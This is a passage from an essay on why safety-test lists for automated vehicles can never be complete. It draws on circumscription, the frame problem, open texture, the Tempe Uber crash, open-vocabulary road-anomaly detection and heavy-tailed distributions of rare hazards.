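If a narrower category Φ would also fit everything known about P, then P is no wider than Φ. So P applies only where it must, given the known facts. If those facts include no leak or missing oar, the program concludes that nothing prevents the crossing and that the boat will get across.

Default logic, which Reiter published in 1980, supports similar conclusions through rules that include a consistency check. For example, a rule might let a program conclude that a braking shuttle will stop in time if the assumption that the brakes and the road are normal is consistent with everything the program knows. The program doesn't have to prove that assumption.

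Both methods give up monotonicity, the property of ordinary logic that new premises never cancel an old conclusion. If the shuttle's engineers add the fact that a lorry has spilled diesel at the junction, the conclusion that the shuttle will stop no longer follows. People also reason this way, and a machine needs to as well, because it could never act if it first had to rule out every possible obstacle.

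Even when the list of facts is correct, the rule "assume as few exceptions as possible" can be ambiguous. A well-known example is the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. Normally guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. In the expected story, the only exception is that the shot kills Fred. But a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives also has only one exception. A simple version of circumscription gives no reason to prefer the first story. Later formalisms handle the example, but finding them took years.

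A more serious problem for safety testing is that these methods can make a favourable conclusion easier to reach when relevant facts are missing. McCarthy states that whether the conclusion about the boat is correct depends on having taken all relevant facts into account. Suppose one team knows about black ice and another does not. On a cold morning, the second team can derive that the shuttle will stop, but the first cannot. This is tolerable for a program that acts, checks the result and corrects itself, but it is a bad basis for certifying a vehicle, since an inspector would be approving the shuttle partly because its makers had overlooked a hazard.

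McCarthy treats circumscription as a rule of inference when the problem is a puzzle, but only as "a rule of conjecture" in real life. By convention, a puzzle contains only what its author mentions and what follows from that and from common sense. A simulator run is similar. If the programmers put no ladder in the simulated town, the engineers can rely on no ladder falling. The engineers have no such guarantee in a real town, so a result from the simulator is only a conjecture there.

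McCarthy objects to replacing the conjecture with a small probability of a sea monster, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider such possibilities at all. The monster is therefore usually not among the outcomes to which they assign probabilities. Similarly, the engineers who had never thought of a falling ladder could not have assigned it a probability.

### Whether relevance can be fixed in advance

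Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for a broader problem. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about three robots that must rescue a battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery without working out that the bomb, which is on the same wagon, will come too. The second works out the consequences of its actions in advance, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers teach the third to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while the robot is listing the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore.

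The third robot shows why a rule such as "consider only what is relevant" doesn't help by itself. The robot still has to sort the relevant from the irrelevant, and examining every item to discard it takes as long as considering it. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that there are no limits set in advance on what could turn out to be relevant to a conclusion. Hubert Dreyfus added that relevance depends on context. A ball rolling into the road matters more near a playground, because a child may follow it, and the playground matters more outside school hours. If a program can recognise each context only by its relevant features, and a wider context determines which features are relevant, the programmer faces what Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts".

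Shanahan replies that the original logical problem is "more-or-less solved", and that people who only want to build useful programs need not worry about objections to a theory of the human mind. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, goes further and calls the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem. Both are right about the history, but their reply helps the shuttle's engineers less, because the logical solutions take the list of effects as given and the engineers don't know whether their list is complete.

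A different reply is that people also miss consequences, so nobody should demand perfection from a machine. Fodor answered that this doesn't settle where to draw the boundary of what to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also records the objection that older, rule-based artificial intelligence succeeded only in narrow domains such as chess, where the designers knew in advance everything that could be relevant. A town junction is a much less closed domain than chess, though still far narrower than the whole of human life.

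The philosophical argument is strong against writing down rules of relevance before looking at the case, but much weaker against testing. Fodor claims that nothing can be ruled out *before* investigation, but engineers do investigate. They know how a camera forms an image and how a tyre grips a wet road, and they can put a vehicle on a track and vary the light. Even if anything could be relevant in principle, it may be that only forty things are relevant to this shuttle. The argument does show that the engineers have to discover those forty things and can't derive them from a general theory of driving.

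### Relevance depends on the system

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) apply the question of relevance to automated driving in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, a conceptual analysis written at Bosch, the German car parts supplier. They describe an open context as having infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects, which nobody can express completely in formal terms. The context also keeps changing, so new characteristics can appear after the vehicle is on sale.

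Poddey and colleagues then argue that the context cannot be described independently of the system, because which parts are relevant depends on the system's purpose and how it was built. Metal structures may matter to a vehicle that uses radar. Heat radiation may not matter to a vehicle without heat sensors, unless the heat otherwise disturbs its equipment. This dependence can shorten the list of conditions, as in Glasmacher and colleagues' catalogue, where the radar cannot detect colour. It can also lengthen the list, since a bridge railing that matters little to a human driver may interfere with a radar.

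The problem is therefore circular, because the engineers need a list of relevant conditions to find out how the shuttle behaves, but they can't write the list without knowing how it behaves. They start with only a model of the shuttle, in their heads or on paper. Poddey and colleagues write T̄ for the expected combination of purpose, context and system, and T† for the real one. They call the possible difference between the two a "deductive gap", and hold that one can open at every step from the first idea to the finished code. This can happen even if nobody makes a careless mistake, because the behaviour of a complex system comes from how its parts interact.

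Driving more kilometres does not obviously remove this circularity. Statistical arguments need a sample that represents real operation, and Poddey and colleagues hold that nobody can establish this for a changing open context without a valid analysis of what matters. Their claim is rather strong, since a truly random sample of the shuttle's operation would include glare about as often as it occurs, whether or not anyone had listed it. But a test fleet doesn't drive a random sample of next year's journeys, and anyone arguing that the difference is harmless needs to know which differences matter.

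### Tests that share the designer's mistake

The circle is more serious because, as Poddey and colleagues point out, a wrong model can produce passing tests. Engineers typically use the same simplified picture of reality to design the system, choose the tests and interpret the results, so a test can appear to support a false assumption. Poddey and colleagues call this a "misleading argument" and consider it much worse than missing evidence.

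Suppose the shuttle's engineers believe that glare doesn't affect the camera software, so they leave low sun out of the training images, the list of dimensions and the simulator. The shuttle passes every test, which seems to confirm the whole design, including the belief about glare.

A short calculation shows how far this could mislead them. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that the shuttle is sound and that it has a fault which causes failure in one situation in a thousand. If they tested 1,800 randomly drawn situations, a faulty shuttle would pass them all with probability 0.165. After 1,800 passes, the probability that the shuttle is sound would rise from 0.5 to

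0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.165) ≈ 0.86.

But if all the failures involve glare and the simulator cannot produce glare, a faulty shuttle passes with probability 1. The same formula then gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the probability of a fault is still 50%, although the engineers believe it has fallen to 14%. A million more runs in the same simulator would make them nearly certain that the shuttle is safe, without providing any evidence about this fault.

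A design can also be safe by luck. Poddey and colleagues define a region for systems that deviate from their makers' model but happen to be acceptable, and they say the misleading argument arises especially there. They worry that society may come to tolerate less risk and that the makers, misunderstanding their own product, will not notice that it has become unacceptable. A change in the surroundings could have a similar effect. If a tall building shades the junction every evening, the shuttle may run for years without meeting low sun, and trouble could first appear after the building is demolished.

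In their scheme, if the model omits a deviation and no "assumption monitor" (a check on whether a design assumption still holds) covers it, only observation of the real world can reveal it. This seems right as long as "real world" includes test tracks, as it does for them. A track test at sunset could expose the glare problem even if the engineers scheduled it for another reason, because the sun shines on the track whether or not anyone has defined a parameter for it.

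Poddey and colleagues propose to make the hidden assumptions explicit. One of their algorithms lists the assumptions behind a design, revises every part of the design to fit them, and adds any new assumptions the revisions introduce. It repeats this until a round adds no new assumptions and the argument meets set quality criteria. The design is then consistent with its listed assumptions. But the first list comes from people thinking hard, in what the paper calls a "conscientious process", and the loop ends when they think of nothing further. This process could well uncover the belief about glare, and it leaves a record that others can criticize. It can't show that the list of assumptions is complete, so Hamlet's problem applies to the assumptions too.

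### From infinitely many characteristics to a finite list

Poddey and colleagues write that a model can never be complete in every respect, but that it can be sufficiently complete for a certain purpose in a given context. They conclude only that a complex system in an open context will never be free of all risk, not that every finite list is inadequate if the context has infinitely many characteristics.

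The stronger conclusion doesn't follow, because it is very easy to define infinitely many characteristics. In another argument about the frame problem, Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists at a time when his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge therefore gives every particle in the universe a new property. A toaster's surroundings also have infinitely many characteristics, including the state of Fodor's fridge, but nobody thinks this makes toasters untestable.

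For a finite list to be safety-sufficient, the unlisted characteristics must make no difference to the outcome once the listed ones are fixed. Many have no effect at all. Others have an effect only through something on the list. On a level road, the distance that a vehicle needs to stop after its wheels start braking is roughly

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 25 km/h, d is about 3.5 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) and about 25 metres on ice (μ = 0.1). Wet leaves, spilled diesel and a hundred substances that nobody has thought of may all be on the road, but to this calculation they matter only through μ. One number can stand for an endless variety of road surfaces. Arguments that limit the physical channels through which the surroundings can affect a system try to repeat this success for the system as a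 whole.

A finite list might be adequate even if infinitely many unlisted characteristics mattered, provided their total effect was small enough. Suppose one of them can reduce the gap between the stopped shuttle and a pedestrian by at most 25 centimetres, the next by at most 12.5, and so on, halving each time. Together they can reduce the gap by at most 50 centimetres. If every test left a gap of at least 80 centimetres with none of these effects present, the pedestrian is also safe in all the untested variants.

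The braking example works because physics supplies the formula. There is no comparable formula for which image features determine whether a learned detector recognizes a cyclist. Such detectors do not always respond smoothly to small changes, so a single small change can turn a comfortable gap into a collision. The engineers may still be right that only a few more conditions matter, but they need evidence from a source other than the model that produced the list.

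Getting this evidence by experiment is laborious even when the list of conditions is finite, because a condition may be harmless alone and dangerous in combination. The shuttle may drive safely in low sun or on a wet road, but be blinded when low sun reflects off a wet road. With 50 candidate conditions, each either present or absent, the engineers could check them one at a time in 50 experiments, but there are also 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. An experiment that finds no effect of glare on a dry road shows only that glare makes no difference on dry roads, which is a measurable example of Dreyfus's point about context.

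Poddey and colleagues are more optimistic about listing losses and hazardous states. They hold that developers can derive a sufficiently complete set of unacceptable losses from the system's purpose and, at a high level of abstraction, can arguably list all its hazardous states. This is plausible because an entry such as "the shuttle hits a person" covers a collision with a pedestrian in glare, a rider thrown from a horse, or someone on a vehicle not yet invented. Such a list can be short because it names outcomes and leaves their causes open, as McCarthy did with the "something" that prevents the boat from crossing. Engineers can use it to identify what must never happen and to support rules such as always keeping enough distance to stop. But to choose a test, they must decide what specifically to put in front of the shuttle, which requires knowing the causes.

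## Open texture: cases that the categories do not decide

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have correctly identified road layout, weather, light, type of road user and speed as the only dimensions that affect safety. Their list can still fail, because someone has to decide which entry each situation belongs to. People settled the meaning of words such as "pedestrian" and "bicycle" with familiar cases in mind, so an unfamiliar case may be neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the category.

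### Waismann's argument

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this possibility in his paper "Verifiability" (1945). In German he called it *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann was attacking a crude form of verificationism, the theory that a statement's meaning lies in the observations that would verify it.

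One of Waismann's examples is the statement "There is a cat next door", which Shapiro and Roberts quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). Someone can go next door, see the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. But suppose it later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Nothing people have said about cats settles which it is, because nobody has needed to decide. Another of his examples is a friend who disappears (Zeifert, *Rethinking Hart*).

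Waismann thinks precise scientific definitions have the same weakness. Chemists could define gold by the lines in its spectrum, and then find a substance that passes every test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann concedes that such things don't happen, but his argument requires only that they might. People define a concept only as far as they have needed to, for example to distinguish gold from its alloys, and overlook other ways a doubt could arise.

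Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the facts about the world determine whether P holds of a. So someone could know everything about the gigantic animal and still not know whether to call it a cat.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because people hesitate over men of medium height, but they know which cases are doubtful and can settle them with a rule. Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. No such rule removes open texture, because nobody knows which case will raise the next doubt. A term with open texture may also cause no hesitation for centuries. "Mother" was clear until medical technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child.

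Two objections limit the argument. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not adequately separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. An observer who can't see whether a shape in the fog is a bollard or a child lacks knowledge, but the meanings of her words are not in doubt. The second objection concerns natural kinds. Many philosophers hold that "gold" refers to whatever kind science discovers the samples to be, so future research will decide the odd cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this theory, but it would help the shuttle's engineers very little. Most of the engineers' terms name things that people make, and "car" is one of the examples for which Shapiro and Roberts find open texture intuitively plausible.

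The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it may or may not ban bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart held that general terms have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. No one weighs the child's fun against the quiet of the park until the toy car turns up.

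A judge decides a borderline case afterwards, with time to hear both sides, but the shuttle has to respond before anyone has decided how to classify the object. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected to Hart that people interpret a rule by its purpose even in clear cases. Engineers could apply this idea by grouping situations that the shuttle handles alike, but they would then have to test the shuttle with a new object before they could classify it.

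### A motorised suitcase at the junction

A traveller rides from the town's station on a motorised suitcase, which is a cabin bag with wheels, a small electric motor and a handlebar. She reaches the shuttle's junction at 10 km/h. The engineers' list has six types of road user.

Nobody would call a woman riding a motorised suitcase a car, a lorry or a bus. She is a little like a motorcyclist, since she sits astride a motor and steers with a handlebar, but she is too slow to keep up with traffic. She is about as fast and as exposed as a slow cyclist, and many bicycles now have motors, but a suitcase has no pedals. She could also count as a pedestrian, since she can put her feet down and stop within a step, and she clearly is one if she stands up and pulls the suitcase behind her.

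For the horse, the engineers simply lacked a word. For the traveller they have three, each with some claim to her.

Their choice affects what the test record seems to show. Each type of road user has 4 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 300 entries on the list. If the engineers count the traveller as a pedestrian, they can cite 300 passed tests with people on foot as evidence that the shuttle is safe around her. If they count her as a motorcyclist, they can cite the 300 motorcyclist tests instead, although neither set included a road user like her.

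The "anything else" entry doesn't solve this, because if nothing settles whether the traveller is a pedestrian, nothing settles whether she belongs under "anything else". Adding this entry makes a list exhaustive only if every other entry has sharp boundaries. In the earlier notation, the description f(x) is undefined for such a case until somebody decides whether the words apply.

Other dimensions have the same difficulty. A steel plate laid over a trench is a drivable surface for a bicycle, but perhaps not for a loaded shuttle. A traffic light with snow packed over its red lamp counts as working to an electrician but not to a driver.

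### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and had a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

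The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue in that lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its previous positions.

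| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
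| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the test vehicle's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no movement history. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that might not have been enough to predict her path, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it had to predict a crossing from the person's observed movement, which it could do only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

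The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that a correct prediction could still have prevented the collision when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle. The vehicle was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph (72 km/h), because the design limited braking to 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³. By the time the software recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres remained.

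Little of this was open texture. A person walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian in ordinary English, and the NTSB calls her one throughout, so "pedestrian" was the right label and the classifier missed it. At most, the four classes left some doubt about how to label a person and a bicycle moving together as one object.

The design turned that wrong label into a wrong prediction because it omitted a common case. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators often met people crossing the road outside crosswalks and were trained for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. It identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

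Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's previous positions when the classification changes, can predict that a pedestrian will cross the road where there is no crossing, and no longer delays emergency braking. It also stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Uber then simulated the crash with the new software, which classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber already knew the details of the accident it was simulating.

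Keeping the previous positions would also help in real cases of open texture. Software that tracks the traveller on her suitcase can predict that she is about to cross the shuttle's path, whichever class it puts her in. It matters less that nobody has settled which label is right if the shuttle's behaviour depends less on the label. Teaching the software that pedestrians may cross anywhere covers only a case that people already knew about.

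### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Stuart Kauffman, Giuseppe Longo, Andrea Roli and colleagues make a stronger claim than Waismann's, that nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, even in principle. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and Roli argue that such uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no rule leads from the known uses to the next one and no algorithm can list them all.

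Longo, Maël Montévil and Kauffman had applied the idea to evolution in *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012). The swim bladder evolved from the lungs of earlier fish and keeps a fish at the right depth. The three argue that nobody could have stated this function beforehand. Similarly, people at the shuttle's junction might use a shopping trolley to carry a child, mark a goal or reserve a parking space. If the claim is correct, a test list that sorts objects by their use can never be final.

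The step from "no natural order" to "no algorithm can list them" is weak, however. A program could print every string of up to a thousand letters and spaces in alphabetical order. The output would be very long but finite, and it would include every use that anyone could describe in English at that length. The program wouldn't separate the descriptions of real uses from the nonsense. The claim is more convincing if it is about recognising uses, but then it needs a separate argument that no program could recognise them as people do when they improvise a tool.

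The claim also matters less if the engineers describe objects by their physical properties. A trolley does the same damage at a given speed whether it was being used as a pushchair or a goalpost. Its use matters mainly because it changes what people nearby do. A parent will run after a trolley with a child in it, but probably not after an empty one.

### Stipulated boundaries

If an ordinary concept leaves cases undecided, engineers can replace it with an exact one designed for a purpose. Rudolf Carnap called this "explication" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new definition can be more or less useful, but not true or false. Engineers might stipulate that a pedestrian is anyone outside a cabin who is moving at less than 12 km/h, which would make the traveller a pedestrian. Standards for operational design domains treat weather similarly, for example by grading rain in millimetres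 per hour.

A stipulated boundary works well against vagueness, but it may not lie where the shuttle's behaviour changes. A cyclist who slows down for the junction would be classified as a pedestrian at 11.9 km/h and as a cyclist again as she rode away. Software that used this definition would keep reclassifying her, and if it also dropped her previous positions each time, it would repeat the failure in Tempe.

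A number also makes a concept more precise only in the respect that somebody chose. The speed limit in the definition is exact, but "cabin" is not, so a cargo bicycle with a rain canopy is again a doubtful case. Millimetres per hour measure how hard it is raining, not whether spray from a burst water main counts as rain. Shapiro and Roberts write that definitions can make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand while open texture remains.

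They add that when an unexpected case arises, speakers can easily decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two meanings, or coin a new term, such as "gestational mother". This is a good reply to the view that open texture makes definitions useless. The engineers need words that will work for the shuttle's working life in one town, so their word for "cat" doesn't have to settle the case of Waismann's giant. But testers, unlike speakers, have to prepare for a new case before it arises. New cases are also quite ordinary in traffic. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that people constantly create and modify objects.

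The engineers could replace types of road user with measurements such as height, width and speed. Every object has a height, so the list would cover every possible object by height, but it might still leave out differences that matter for safety. For example, a learned detector may miss a pedestrian in a carnival costume even if she has the same height and speed as other people at the junction.

### Recognition without a fixed class list

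Another reply is to remove the class list from the vehicle's software. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, was trained on captioned pictures to represent images and phrases as points in the same mathematical space. Software can therefore compare part of a camera image with any phrase, including "person riding a suitcase".

In practice, these open-vocabulary methods still need candidate phrases to compare the image with. According to Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, no list that people write by hand can realistically cover all anomalies, and a very long list can make the software worse at recognising ordinary things. Their system, Clipomaly, builds part of the list while it runs. It compares each part of the image with the names of standard road-scene classes, converts the matches into probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and calculates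 the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

With four classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17, while four equal probabilities give 1.39. A high value means no known class stands out, so the system marks the region as unknown. It then looks for a suitable name, either in a large dictionary or with a separate image-tagging model, and adds it to its vocabulary.

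Reichard and colleagues tested Clipomaly on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images of obstacles such as lost tyres and stones, strange vehicles, and animals. The version with the tagging model scored 84.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many anomalous pixels a system finds with how many of its alarms are correct. UNO, an earlier method, scored 82.4. But when set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, this version of Clipomaly also flagged 14.9% of the ordinary ones, while UNO flagged 9.2%. Reichard and colleagues consider these false alarms less serious because the pixels still receive a meaningful label. The dictionary version needs less computing power, which makes it more practical for a vehicle, but it scored 76.5 and flagged 27.4% of the ordinary pixels.

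*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses CLIP, partly to suppress false alarms in the background, and reports the best results so far on RoadAnomaly and two other benchmarks. These are real advances, but half of the RoadAnomaly images show animals, which are missing from the standard road-scene classes but common in captioned pictures on the internet. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a system recognises things missing from one list, which is easier than recognising something new to the world. Large language models can also be too slow to run as often as a vehicle plans its path, according to *Vision and Language* (2026).

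A vehicle that recognises a hazard must also act on it. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models built on vision-language or video-generation models. The researchers digitally inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a parked car into the vehicle's path in 4,273 real driving scenes, 0.5 to 2 seconds ahead. Because nothing else in the images changed, any difference in the planned path came from the inserted object.

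The models reacted weakly, and even in the best combination of model, object and warning time, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Two of the models write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian was in the way, they nearly always mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but most of their plans didn't include hard enough braking. Almost any class list would include pedestrians, so a missing class can't explain these failures.

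Theodoridis and colleagues then gave one model a short course of extra training on edited scenes. Before the training, its reaction to the inserted objects improved the safety score by 0.5 percentage points. Afterwards, the improvement was 41.4 points. For animals, which the extra training did not include, the figures were 0.1 and 28.1 points. They conclude that dangerous scenarios are open-ended but require a much smaller set of behaviours, such as emergency braking, which training can cover directly. This is the most promising reply to open texture, because a vehicle that brakes for anything solid in its path doesn't have to classify a suitcase rider as a pedestrian or something else. However, the evidence covers only planned paths over four seconds, and nobody drove a vehicle with the retrained model.

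The animal result also shows why the engineers still need a test list. The behaviour was emergency braking in both cases, but the gain was about a third smaller for animals than for the objects in the training scenes. The two test sets contained different scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that success still depends on what is in the road. To find out whether the shuttle brakes for a rolling barrel or a fallen ladder, somebody has to think of that object and include it in a test.

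Removing the class list from the software can even make testing harder. The engineers could test a six-class detector on every class, but a system that accepts any phrase has no list of classes to work through. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on hazards outside the usual labels, encourages researchers to build new datasets of these hazards, which would let everyone measure progress. But each dataset is also a finite list of things that somebody has already found. A model that can name the barrel may still not respond to it as it does to the tyres, stones and animals in such a dataset.

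## Rare events and heavy-tailed distributions

Horses, falling ladders and motorised suitcases are all rare at the shuttle's junction, so the engineers might accept that they can't list such things in advance. They could run the shuttle and fix each unexpected problem as it arises. Their list would never be exhaustive, but the risk from what it left out would keep shrinking, and might eventually become small enough to make the list risk-bounded.

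Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, challenged this plan in a 2018 position paper, "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling". He argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. Most of the remaining risk may lie in a huge number of event types, each so rare that fixing it barely reduces the total risk.

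### Ten hazards or a million

Suppose two driverless cars each meet a hazardous surprise once per 100,000 miles on average. All surprises do equal harm, and the engineers fix each type perfectly as soon as they see it. One car's risk comes from 10 equally likely types of surprise, and the other's from 1,000,000.

| | Ten-type car | Million-type car |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with one particular type | 1 million miles | 100 billion miles |
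| Types met after 10 million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Share of the risk that the fixes have removed | Practically all | About 0.01% |
| Distance needed to halve the risk | About 700,000 miles | About 69 billion miles |

After 10 million miles, the chance that the ten-type car has not encountered a given type is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The million-type car has encountered about 100 surprises, nearly always all of different types, and about 999,900 types remain. Its engineers have made ten times as many repairs as the ten-type car's, but the average distance between surprises has risen only from 100,000 miles to about 100,010.

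In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used larger numbers. He compared two vehicles that each meet a surprise once per million miles, one with 100 types of surprise and the other with 100,000. Each drives a billion test miles, about 25 return trips on every road in the world. The vehicle with 100 types meets each about ten times. The vehicle with 100,000 types meets only 1% of them, and the distance between its surprises rises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

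At the start of testing, both cars in the table have the same safety record. Engineers could eventually distinguish them by how soon a type of surprise repeats. If the engineers logged surprises without fixing them, the ten-type car would have about a 70% chance of a repeat within its first five surprises. The million-type car would have, on average, about 1,250 surprises over 125 million miles before its first repeat.

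### How fast the unseen risk shrinks

A few real hazards are common and most are rare, so the first fixes remove much more risk than the later ones. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the mathematics of this situation. In the model, each observation is a ball that falls at random into one of infinitely many boxes. For the cars, a ball is a surprise and a box is a type of surprise, with the boxes ordered from most to least likely.

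The important case is a power law, in which the probability of the j-th type falls as

p_j ∝ j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1.

A larger α means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability in the rarer types. The hundredth type is 10,000 times rarer than the most common one when α = 0.5, but only about 316 times rarer when α = 0.8.

A rough argument shows how quickly engineers discover new types of surprise. After n surprises, they have typically seen the types with a probability above 1/n and missed the rest. Leaving out constants, j^(−1/α) is above 1/n when j is below n^α, so the number of types seen grows as n^α. The sum of p_j from type J onward shrinks as J^(1−1/α), so setting J = n^α shows that the total probability of the unseen types shrinks as n^(α−1). Gnedin and colleagues prove both rates for large n.

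Here n counts the surprises that a car would have met if nobody had fixed anything, so it is proportional to the distance driven. If the fixes are perfect, the unseen probability is also the share of the original risk that remains. With k equally likely types, by contrast, this share falls exponentially, averaging (1 − 1/k)^n, or roughly e^(−n/k). The table shows how much of the current unseen risk remains after further driving. For the ten equally likely types, it starts after ten surprises have been logged.

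| Total data grows by a factor of | Ten equally likely types | Power law, α = 0.5 | Power law, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% | 32% | 63% |
| 100 | Practically nothing | 10% | 40% |
| 10,000 | Practically nothing | 1% | 16% |

A fleet that doubled its total mileage every year would cut its unseen risk by 29% a year with α = 0.5, but by only 13% a year with α = 0.8. Under a power law the risk never stops falling, so *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post that uses a self-driving car as an example, goes too far in concluding that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails. But a hundredfold improvement, from one surprise per 100,000 miles to one per 10 million, would take 10,000 times as much data with α = 0.5 and 10 billion times as much with α = 0.8, a case that Koopman's "ceiling" describes fairly.

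New discoveries also become less frequent under a power law, so a month with few new types doesn't show that the list is nearly finished. A better sign is the share of logged types that have occurred exactly once. As the log grows, this share falls towards zero if the list is short, since every type eventually repeats, but under a power law it settles near α, according to Gnedin and colleagues. If 800 of the 1,000 types in a long log have occurred only once, α is probably about 0.8.

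### Whether driving has such a tail

Researchers mention the "long tail" of driving much more often than they measure it. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) notes that the term has no clear definition and that its authors knew of no analysis of the tail's properties. The paper attributes the difficulty to the rarity of safety-critical events in high-dimensional environments. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the conditions in an operational design domain as long-tailed and "potentially even heavy-tailed". Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

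We should expect very many rare types because ordinary features combine. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both of these arrangements.

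Combinations of common features can produce a long tail of rare situations. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features, such as a wet road or a person holding a sign, each occur in 10% of situations, independently of one another. Each combination of present and absent features is one type of situation, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 types. About 96% of situations belong to the 6,196 types with at most four features present. The other 4% are spread over more than a million types, and even the most common of these occurs only once in about 490,000 situations. A log of 100,000 situations would miss nearly all of these rarer types, even though the distribution is not a power law.

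The same calculation reveals a weakness in the argument, because the number of types depends on how they are defined. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, point out that n independent features give 2ⁿ scenario classes, so each added feature doubles the number of types, as the extra yes-or-no attributes did on the shuttle's list. Nobody can say how heavy the tail of driving situations is without first defining what makes two situations the same type.

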